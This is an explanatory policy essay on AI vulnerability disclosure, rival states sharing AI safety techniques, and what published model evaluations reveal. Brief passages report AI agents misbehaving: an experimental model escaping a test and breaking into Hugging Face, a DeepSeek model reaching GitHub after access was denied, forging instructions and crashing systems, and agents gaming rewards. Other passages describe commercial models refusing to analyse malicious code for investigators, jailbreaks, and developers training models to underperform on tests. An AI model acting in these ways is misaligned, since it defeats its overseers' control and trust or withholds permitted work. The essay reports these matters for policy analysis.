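Attackers don't seem to have benefited much so far. VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks using only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding. But we can't infer much from this about the flaws not yet disclosed, because Anthropic withholds their details. For each one in its ledger, Anthropic publishes little more than a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description. Nobody can recover the description from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the description, anybody can check that the two match. In 1939, Leo Szilard wanted journal editors to do much the same, by recording the date of a discovery while keeping its content from the enemy.

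### Shorter deadlines

Anthropic and Google are giving defenders less time to fix flaws before publishing them, although slow defenders might be expected to need more. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company will generally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and other flaws after 45, starting with those it reports on January 1, 2027. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will go from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026).

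Both argue that secrecy no longer lasts. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Anthropic as saying that a bug one model can find "is increasingly likely to be found by another". In the worked example, this corresponds to a higher *a*, which adds much more to the harm from silence than to the harm from publication but doesn't make the fix arrive sooner.

The ledger provides some evidence of rediscovery. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so somebody else had presumably noticed them. But he misreads a jump in entries marked as duplicates, from two to 1,670 in two months, as a sign that others were finding the same flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings.

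Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, expects the new deadlines to make maintainers "burn out and give up". Anthropic has already had to give maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that had passed its existing 90-day limit. Its new policy allows a 14-day extension when a maintainer is making progress and exempts findings that no human has reviewed.

A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes to attackers. Anyone can find the flaw by comparing the old and new code of an open-source program, and AI makes this faster. Many users will not have installed the patch by then, so Anthropic plans to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Some developers now try to draw less attention to their fixes. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Ruano Rincón, 2026) quotes an April 2026 message in which the Linux developer Willy Tarreau says he had predicted the end of embargoes,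 the agreed periods of silence before a fix. He now leaves unneeded details out of his notes on code changes and releases the fix.

### Telling the state first

China handles the same problem by giving its government early access to information about flaws. Since September 2021, its rules have required a company that learns of a flaw in its product to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, usually long before a patch is ready. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, and may not give unpublished details to foreigners other than the maker.

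The rules encourage but do not require outsiders who find a flaw to report it to the ministry. But in December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. One of the company's engineers had found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used software component, and the company had told Log4j's maintainer, an American foundation, without promptly informing the ministry.

Such a rule raises *a* to 1 for the Chinese state while everyone else is still waiting for the patch. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to a rise in attacks by Chinese groups using previously unknown flaws. The timing is consistent with that, but it doesn't prove that the ministry passes flaws to hackers. American intelligence agencies also keep some flaws for their own use, as the 2017 leak of their hacking tools showed, but American law doesn't generally require private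 researchers to report flaws to them first.

Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, briefly tried something closer to Anthropic's approach. On August 14, 2026, it opened a public ledger of flaws that its GLM models had found. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the total as 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai rated over 1,000 of them critical or high severity. The company later removed the ledger and said it would publish future findings through state vulnerability databases, according to Alex Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI.

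Colville takes the removal as a sign that Chinese laboratories can disclose only what the government allows. Z.ai had said it listed only flaws that were already public. If so, closing the ledger made little difference to attackers or defenders, though outsiders lost a way to check the company's claims. The move to state databases matters more for unpublished flaws. Chinese developers can still read Anthropic's ledger, and a repair to Linux protects Chinese servers as well as American ones. Foreign maintainers benefit less from Z.ai's findings if a Chinese ministry sees them first.

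## Sharing safety techniques with a rival

Rival states share software such as Linux, but not their nuclear weapons or their most advanced AI models. An accident in one country can still kill people in the other, so each side has a reason to want the other's systems to be safe. Since the early 1960s, American officials have had to decide several times whether they could help make a rival's systems safer without also making the rival stronger.

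### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

Around the end of 1960, members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to stop a pilot from taking off with one. The remedy was the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered these locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them.

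The earliest locks were simple devices in a weapon's control and firing systems. Later ones are much harder to separate from the weapon. Some scramble information that the warhead needs to detonate properly, and some ruin the warhead if anybody tampers with it. An engineer could explain an early lock in general terms, but a full explanation of a later one would reveal a lot about the warhead.

The United States told the Soviet Union about the locks because American locks could not stop a Soviet officer from firing a Soviet weapon without orders. The news was also relevant to the Soviet fear that West Germany would gain control of the American weapons stationed there. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at an arms-control conference in Michigan, and a scholarly journal printed the speech the following year. Soviet readers could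 learn from it that such locks were possible and that the Americans were fitting them to weapons in allied hands.

The disclosure gave away little, since a coded lock doesn't increase a missile's range or a warhead's power. It did reveal that some American forces would need codes from their superiors before they could fire, which might tempt an enemy to attack the people and radio links that supply the codes. The Soviets later had locks too, but it is unclear how much these owed to the American example, because Soviet leaders had strong reasons of their own to keep control of their weapons.

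### Why the United States helped some rivals and not others

*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) compares four occasions when the United States could have shared nuclear safety and security technology. It draws on archives and interviews with people in a position to know how officials decided whether to share it.

| Country | Period | American decision | Contact between weapons scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
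| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Shared the idea of coded locks | Little needed for so simple an idea |
| China | 1990–99 | Withheld | New, and broken off in 1999 |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Withheld | Very little |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Shared more complex techniques | Close, and growing since 1988 |

Friendship between governments doesn't explain this pattern. The United States shared the idea of the locks with the Soviet Union, its main enemy, in the years of the Berlin and Cuban crises, but withheld the technology from Pakistan even after 2001, when Pakistan was helping the United States in Afghanistan.

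Ding argues that the outcome of sharing a safety technique depends on how complex the technology is. A country can convey a simple concept in general terms, and the recipient's engineers can work out the rest. Complex techniques require engineers from both countries to work together and trust one another. The recipients need tacit knowledge, and the helpers have to judge, case by case, how much they can explain without giving away a weapon's design.

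By 1994 American and Russian weapons scientists had that kind of relationship. In 1988 they had measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. After the Soviet Union collapsed, they worked together on storing and monitoring bomb material. They agreed beforehand on what they could discuss and kept to procedures and general techniques rather than particular warhead designs.

American and Chinese laboratories began a similar exchange in 1994, but it ended in 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had kept the lock technology from China for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. Some officials in the next administration had the same worry about Pakistan.

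Four cases can't settle the matter, however. The only simple technology in the study is also the only case from the 1960s, so the effect of complexity is hard to separate from that of the period. Russia and China are a better comparison, because both cases fall in the 1990s, but they differ in more than the scientists' contacts. Russia already had advanced warheads, so it had less to learn from American ones, and Washington feared that a bankrupt Russian state would lose track of its weapons. Scientists who took part may also overrate the importance of their friendships when interviewed years later. The study explains when countries share safety technology, but it doesn't show that the sharing prevented accidents.

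### The recipient's fear of a backdoor

Pakistan had its own reason to be wary. According to the same New York Times report, Pakistani officials suspected that American technology in their warheads might contain a hidden "kill switch", which would let the Americans disable the weapons. The United States instead paid for training and for equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles. Pakistani officials have since said that their weapons have code locks of Pakistani design.

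A published concept avoids this problem, because the recipient builds the device and knows what is in it. The same applies to software that outsiders can inspect. In 2001 the American government adopted an encryption standard designed by two Belgians, after a public competition in which cryptographers around the world tried to break the entries. Much of the world now relies on it. By contrast, the government's standards agency withdrew a random-number generator in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened suspicions that American intelligence had planted a weakness in it. Because the generator's design was public, cryptographers had been able to identify the problem and publish a warning in 2007, but by then it was already a standard.

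A recipient worried about backdoors is more likely to trust a complex device if it can take the device apart. The country supplying the device may want to prevent this because it could reveal secrets.

### Would safer weapons be more dangerous?

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes another objection to helping Pakistan. Some American policymakers feared that a government with better control over its weapons would keep more of them ready to fire, increasing the overall risk.

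An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that someone in the rival's forces fires without permission, and a 0.5 per cent chance that its leaders order a launch because of a false alarm. Locks cut the chance of unauthorised firing to 0.2 per cent but don't affect false alarms, so the total falls from 1.5 to 0.7 per cent. If both chances grow in proportion to the number of weapons kept ready, the locks reduce the risk unless the rival increases that number to more than about 2.1 times what it was. A rival that keeps almost all its weapons in storage could easily do that, but one that already has most of them on alert could not.

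One reply is that states raise readiness for reasons that have little to do with locks. For example, American bombs in Europe were on allied aircraft before the bombs had locks. But Kennedy's order also covered weapons "to be dispersed", so the locks may have made further deployments easier to accept.

A better reply is that a government that expects an attack will probably take its weapons out of storage whether or not they have locks, and the locks would be most valuable then. The objection is therefore strongest where a government keeps its weapons in storage in peacetime mainly because it distrusts its own troops.

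The country offering help can also choose techniques that don't make high readiness more attractive. For example, better alarms on a storage vault or better records of bomb material protect weapons in storage but not a weapon on a launcher.

### Which AI safety research rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, take the case of the locks as one precedent for AI. Researchers already cooperate a good deal. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in such work:

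- It may advance the global frontier, meaning the most capable AI that anybody can build. A country that would rather have such gains to itself would object, as would people who think the capabilities are too dangerous to develop at all.
- It may help the rival more than the country that shares it, and so narrow the leader's advantage.
- It may expose other secrets. To estimate what AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers may need to know in detail how that infrastructure works.
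- It may give a hostile partner an opening to do harm, such as planting a backdoor in shared software or misusing shared computers.

The last risk is smaller for a published paper than for joint work, because readers don't get access to the publisher's systems. The other risks are just as large, and the author can't choose which rivals read the paper.

Bucknall and colleagues then apply the four risks to areas where governments or researchers have proposed to cooperate. They judge that it is easier to cooperate on verification methods and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

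Verification methods check a claim, such as how much computing power a company says it used to train a model. A method for checking that figure doesn't teach anybody to train a better model. Designers can also limit what an inspector learns. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, and something similar might work for data centres. The main danger is that an inspector who comes to count chips may also notice how the building is guarded, which is the same kind of problem that Coe and Vaynman described for arms control.

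A partner that helped to design the checking equipment could plant a flaw in it and later pretend to comply. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, much as the encryption competition invited attacks. Methods for verifying how computing power is used are still at an early stage, so for now researchers would be sharing unfinished work.

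Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a rule for what to do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. They mostly record what all parties already know, so they needn't reveal secrets. Two countries could agree on how to check that a company protects its models from theft, while each company keeps its defences secret. The risk is more political, because governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products.

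Infrastructure is harder to share because it has many uses. A computing cluster built for safety research can also train a dangerous model, and a partner could tamper with shared software. Some infrastructure is an exception. For example, the British AI Security Institute has made public Inspect, a general framework for running tests. Evaluations rank as harder to share partly because developers can also use the methods for eliciting a model's capabilities to improve the model.

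This ranking is based on the researchers' judgement, not on a record of leaks, and it compares only risks, not benefits. Sharing protocols carries little risk of capability transfer, largely because the rival already knows most of what is in them, but for the same reason it may do little to make the rival's models safer. Protocols are probably most useful for improving mutual understanding. If Washington and Beijing mean the same thing by an "incident", a warning from one is less likely to confuse the other.

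### Safety research that also improves models

The locks were unusually separate from the weapon's power. RAND argues that AI safety techniques are often dual-use, meaning they can also make a model more capable or serve aims the publisher dislikes.

Its clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The method works whatever values the raters hold, so it can teach a model to respect freedom and equality or to follow the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party.

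Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models more useful as well as safer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly as work on safety. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Developers around the world then adopted the technique for commercial chatbots. No one could have shared only the part that made models safer, because following instructions well is both a safety property and most of what customers pay for.

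Interpretability research studies how a model works internally, in the hope of showing that it is safe to use. RAND notes that discoveries in this field have inspired more efficient designs in a few cases. For example, researchers had found parts of language models that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. In 2022 a team based mainly at Stanford used this finding to design and test a type of model called H3, which needs less computation on long texts. Efficient designs are especially valuable to Chinese developers because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips.

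This example is weaker evidence than the example of human feedback. Interpretability contributed only one of several ideas in H3, and few safety papers lead to anything similar. A publisher could reasonably release most interpretability work and review more carefully the occasional result that suggests a better way to build models.

RAND also applies the readiness objection to AI. More reliable models would be more attractive to China's armed forces, which might then use them where a remaining fault could start a crisis. As with nuclear weapons, the objection depends on whether doubts about safety are holding the armed forces back. If they would adopt the models anyway, better safety techniques would reduce the danger.

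Many people doubt that withholding such research achieves much, because China's skilled researchers would soon make the same discoveries. RAND partly agrees but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if progress at the leading companies speeds up.

That reply is sound for techniques that mainly add capability, but the same delay does harm when a technique mainly adds safety, because Chinese developers would spend those months building and releasing models without the protection. The harm would fall partly on Americans, many of whom use Chinese models. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese models with downloadable weights. When an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging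 Face, the platform used a Chinese model to investigate, because commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

Sharing safeguards wouldn't fully solve this problem either, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove many of its protections. A technique is much more useful here if it still works after someone tries to remove it.

RAND recommends starting with less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting. The United States might also learn from China, since all three of China's AI regulations in force in early 2025 required some form of incident reporting.

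### Government talks in 2026

The two governments have since begun talks on some of these subjects, and in Beijing in May 2026 they agreed to hold a new round on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that argument too, which gives them a reason to say less in the talks.

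In September, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the arrangement to the Cold War hotline and says it has no means of verification or enforcement. The American statement referred to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese statement referred to AI.

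Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the agreement defined an "incident" and who would answer at each end. The channel was still not operating in mid-November, and communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

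Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also spoke in favour of minimal safeguards. When asked what they would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

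The incident channel is the kind of protocol that Bucknall and colleagues consider relatively safe. An exchange on testing could be equally safe if it covered general practice, but much less safe if it covered elicitation. Neither government has announced that it has given the other a specific safety technique, so the talks haven't yet shown whether one can be shared without adding capability.

Ding's findings suggest that sharing more complex techniques would require regular contact between engineers as well as ministers. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in November that some technical-level conversations had taken place, but that he had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

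Nuclear specialists have kept up such contacts even when relations between their countries were bad. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how Stanford researchers built on much older relationships to work with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020 on problems such as protection against nuclear terrorism. In July 2026, American and Chinese experts met again at a nuclear security centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier. NTI, an American non-profit that helped organise the meeting, says that strategic competition has derailed official work on nuclear security (NTI, 2026).

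## What a published AI evaluation gives a rival

Bucknall and colleagues rank evaluations among the harder kinds of safety research to share with a rival. AI companies and government institutes still publish them regularly, and a rival developer can read them without signing an agreement. Scores and test methods have quite different uses, so what the rival gains depends on which it reads.

### The parts of an evaluation report

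The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a good example in July 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* covers a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month earlier with downloadable weights. Developers' own reports include similar evaluations. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 describes how the company tested the model against known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

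Most of the table's examples come from these two reports. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack.

| Part | Example | What a rival can understand from it | What a rival can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | GLM-5.2 got 21.4% on ExploitBench, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview got 57.2% | How far behind it is | Invest with more confidence, since a higher score is possible |
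| Judgement of danger | CAISI put GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with an American model four months older | What worries the publisher | Very little |
| Test tasks | The 41 Chrome flaws | What the testers mean by hacking ability | Train a model on them, or on similar tasks |
| Elicitation method | A prompt without which GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics | How hard the testers tried | Improve its own model immediately |
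| Sample outputs | CAISI reported how detailed GLM-5.2's biology answers were, but not the answers | Whether the danger is real | Copy any hazardous content |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | GLM-5.2 never refused in ten attack-building tasks, and OpenAI reported on known jailbreaks | How much the developer relies on refusals | Misuse the model |

CAISI compares models with one another and doesn't say how much hacking ability would be too much. Other reports measure models against thresholds fixed in advance. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, where yellow calls for stronger safeguards and red for a halt. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), it put most of the models it tested in the yellow zone for persuading and manipulating people, and couldn't rule out yellow for biological and chemical risks.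 A foreign reader can learn from these judgements roughly where the laboratory thinks developers should slow down or stop, but they don't help anybody build a better model.

Publishing a weakness in a model's safeguards exposes the model to attack, and the effect depends on who controls the model. After a jailbreak becomes known, OpenAI can change the models on its own servers, while Z.ai has no way to change the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded. But skilled attackers can remove the refusals from those copies anyway, so they learn little from the published weakness.

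### A score as proof

A high score can show rivals that a level of capability is possible, which is especially useful to them when the public can't use the model. Few outsiders could try Mythos Preview, so a developer could learn from CAISI's figures how much better than GLM-5.2 a model could be.

Four weeks after CAISI published its evaluation results, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2 in the company's own test. CAISI's publication is very unlikely to have caused this improvement, because four weeks is very little time to plan and carry out such training, and Z.ai didn't need an American government report to know that American models were ahead. Published scores probably influence decisions made months before a model's release, such as how much computing power to spend on one skill, and companies rarely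 explain those decisions in public.

Bucknall and colleagues describe a related effect, benchmark-chasing, in which developers work harder on a skill because a difficult public test for it exists. They add that this could be useful if the test measured safety.

### Tests as training material

Developers now train models to work as agents largely through reinforcement learning, which requires a task, a place to attempt it and an automatic way to tell whether the attempt succeeded. A good hacking test supplies all three. RAND therefore warned that an evaluation of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks could also help train that ability. Bucknall and colleagues add that even a developer that never trains on the tasks can use the score to decide which changes to keep.

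The best measured case is CTF-Dojo, a set of 658 capture-the-flag challenges generated automatically from public material. In each, the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The format began as a contest for people and became the usual way to test models' hacking skills. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), researchers used the challenges for training instead. They recorded models' attempts, kept 486 that had found the flag, and trained other models on them. According to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), scores rose by up to 11.6 percentage points.

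This is good evidence that test material can teach the skill, and that a few hundred examples can be enough. The researchers measured the gain on more than 300 tasks from three established tests, so the models hadn't simply memorised the training puzzles. Solutions written by human players were crucial, especially when weaker models had produced the attempts. An evaluator who publishes worked solutions with the tasks therefore gives away more than one who publishes only the tasks.

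But 11.6 points was the largest gain, not the typical one. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* also objects that the researchers checked only whether an attempt had found the flag, so a model could have learned shortcuts from attempts that cheated. CTF-Dojo is also weak evidence of what a rival gains from a published evaluation that it would otherwise lack, since its challenges came from public material that a rival could have collected without any safety evaluation. The same is largely true of one of CAISI's own tests, which uses 285 difficult challenges from an Arizona State University cybersecurity platform.

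Similarly, *Cyber-Zero* (2025) notes that SWE-Gym, an open training environment for software engineering, led to substantial gains on SWE-bench, a widely used public test of the same work.

Z.ai used the method at a much larger scale for GLM-5.3. It kept GLM-5.2's underlying model and changed only the later stages of training. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, those stages used a larger and more varied set of practice environments, some of which rewarded the model for finding security flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, up from 77.2 for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, a test of exploiting them, it completed 105 of 869 tasks within two hours, up from 29.

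Z.ai calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. "Emergent" is only partly right, because the company deliberately trained the model to find flaws. Unexpectedly, the model's ability to exploit them improved more. A developer that trains a model on what looks like a defensive test may therefore also give it an offensive skill.

Nothing in the model card or the article suggests that Z.ai trained on the published tests. The company needed more practice environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them and a separate agent score each attempt. For a company that can do this, a foreign test set saves some work but isn't essential. A published test set probably helps a smaller group more, because the group may not be able to build reliable environments itself.

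### Signs of training to the test

An evaluator can look for signs that a developer trained on a public test by comparing the model's results on that test with its results on a private one. CAISI used SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, and PortBench, its own unpublished test of translating programs from one language into another.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Difference |
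|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 | 33.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 | 26.4 |
| Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 3.0 |

GLM-5.2 was less than six points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one. The wider gap is a reason to suspect that Z.ai trained heavily on problems like the public ones, but it doesn't show that Z.ai or any other developer did. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 also did much worse on the private test, and nobody would infer from this alone that Anthropic had trained on the answers. The tests measure different skills, and PortBench may be better at separating strong models from very strong ones.

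### Elicitation as transfer

A rival needs computing power and time to train on a test set, but it can copy a prompt in seconds. Bucknall and colleagues therefore consider sharing elicitation methods particularly sensitive. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step". In 2022 researchers from the University of Tokyo and Google published a paper showing that adding this instruction raised one OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent, and anyone who read it could use the same method. Some developers later put such instructions into their models' system prompts, and newer models reason step by step without being instructed to.

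The evidence is strongest for this kind of case because the effect was large, the researchers measured it directly, and other developers clearly adopted the method. But the gain was in ordinary reasoning. Evaluators have much better reason to withhold a method that gets a model to help with weapons, so a similar gain in that area would be hard to document from public sources.

To get the best results from the model, CAISI used the mathematics prompt that Z.ai had published with it. The prompt instructs the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. Some of the 5–10 per cent gain may come from answers being easier to mark rather than from better mathematics.

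Developers also test their models with supporting software from other countries. For several tests, Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming agents, and the model's card gives the version, time limits and permitted websites. With those details, others can repeat the tests, and another developer can learn a set-up that works.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* evaluates GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without looking for special ways to raise their scores. A rival therefore has no new method to copy, but the institute acknowledges that its results probably slightly understate what the models can do.

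### Shared measures and limits

Evaluations can also help rivals agree on facts. On ExploitBench, Z.ai measured 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 24 and 32 per cent. Chinese, British and American testers got nearly the same results for both models because they used a test that anybody can run.

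CAISI also combines many tests into a single scale, which works much like chess ratings. It gives each model an ability *A* and each task a difficulty *D*. The odds that the model solves the task are then:

odds = 10^((*A* − *D*)/400)

A model has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task when its ability rating equals the task's difficulty, and about a 91 per cent chance when its rating is 400 points higher. The method also lets testers estimate results for tasks they haven't run, but these estimates can be unreliable. Kimi K3's rating for hacking, for example, has a wide margin of error because it is based only on ExploitBench.

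People can agree on a model's score and still disagree about how dangerous it is. Z.ai presents GLM-5.3's hacking skills mainly as a gain for defenders, while some Americans treat the same skills as a threat. A developer's warning about its own model is weak evidence of danger, because calling a model "too dangerous to release" is good advertising. The warning is more believable when the company gives something up. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios. Two weeks is a small sacrifice, but it shows American readers that at least one Chinese company thought the risk justified a delay.

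If two governments wanted to limit what models can do, they would need a test that both trusted. Developers normally want high scores, but under a limit they would want low ones, and could train a model to do badly on the known tasks in a public test. A secret test would avoid this, but one of the governments would have to accept questions it couldn't see. Published evaluations show that both sides can measure the same thing, but they don't yet provide a test that both could trust to enforce a limit.

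### Chinese uptake of AI risk ideas

If foreign publications improve understanding, Chinese institutions and researchers should show some sign of it. Similar ideas are not enough evidence, because people who work on similar systems may develop the same concerns independently. It helps to know whether a Chinese author cites foreign work and whether the concern predates the publication that supposedly caused it.

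The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) finds that the association's main job is to represent China abroad, and that it doesn't appear to be set up to test models itself. The association is a network of existing institutions, and its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

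Singer and colleagues see it as an example of safety ideas spreading between political systems. The association's founders had taken part in international discussions, including the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, which helped make the subject respectable in China. But a few Chinese scientists were already concerned in the late 2010s, before any government had an AI safety institute. Foreigners seem to have supplied the model for an institution and some political cover, rather than the original concern. Much of this influence came through meetings, not published tests. The government probably gave its backing more because it wanted to take part in global decisions than because it feared AI.

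China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from September 2026, is harder to attribute. It lists risks that closely resemble those in American system cards, such as models that deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or acquire resources without permission. The first version, from September 2024, had already warned that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans, although *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) presents loss of control as an addition in version 3.0. Recent foreign incidents may have influenced the 2026 version, but they weren't the source of the idea.

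Clearer evidence of influence comes from an article of September 30, 2026, in which a Chinese expert used American companies' disclosures to persuade Chinese officials. Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute under the Beijing city government, published it in *Study Times*, a newspaper that the Central Party School produces for Communist Party officials. According to Colville, Zeng pointed to the trouble OpenAI and Anthropic have had in controlling their agents, and argued that nobody should deploy superintelligent AI until scientists have confirmed that humans can control it.

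Chinese developers have found the same problems in their own models. Colville's review of their technical papers describes agents that look for ways to earn a reward without doing the task. DeepSeek reported that one of its models reached the code-sharing site GitHub after the company denied it access, tried to forge official instructions and brought down internal systems. Xiaomi and Z.ai reported agents that used the network to look for answers. These companies may have learned what to look for from foreign papers, but they would have noticed a system crash without that help.

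Researchers' concerns don't always lead to caution. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has said that international cooperation will be needed to keep the whole world safe once AI systems can improve themselves, but he has also named self-improving AI and superintelligence as his company's goals. Thorbecke adds that Chinese officials publicly dismiss warnings of human extinction as American fearmongering.

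Interest can also fade. In April 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, launched a safety test for AI models covering topics such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". A year later it published results only on hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a broader programme again, but the tests it highlights cover areas such as AI coding tools and smartphones.

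### Who discloses safety results

China's developers publish few safety results. In October 2026 the American research company SemiAnalysis reported on 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released from 2021 to September 15, 2026. According to The Indian Express, it found a published safety result for the specific model in 31 cases, or 3.6 per cent. The result was available by the time of release in only nine cases. SemiAnalysis counted tests of harmful answers, privacy and resistance to jailbreaks as well as dangerous-capability evaluations, but not general statements that a company had tested a model. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, although the companies may have run tests privately.

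SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for American companies, so the figure doesn't measure the gap between the two countries. It also makes Chinese practice look somewhat worse than it is for the models that matter most. The nine companies made 857 releases, about 95 each, and most of those can't have been leading models. An American count that included every minor version back to 2021 would probably look poor as well.

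SemiAnalysis also made the narrower but more telling finding that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models. Nationality doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) put two American companies, xAI and Meta, in the same lower group as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all with major gaps in what they disclose about risk.

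Some Chinese companies have since disclosed more. Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model and included independent tests of severe risks, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Research institutes had begun doing so earlier. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published an English update to the Shanghai laboratory's risk report in February. An expert from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

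Chinese companies often release their models' weights, so American officials can run the models on their own servers and test whatever they like. A Chinese institute can't do that with Mythos Preview and has to rely on what Anthropic and the American and British governments publish. China therefore depends more on American reports to understand its rival's models than the United States does on Chinese ones. American reports also carry more of the risk of capability transfer.

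### Testing a rival's model

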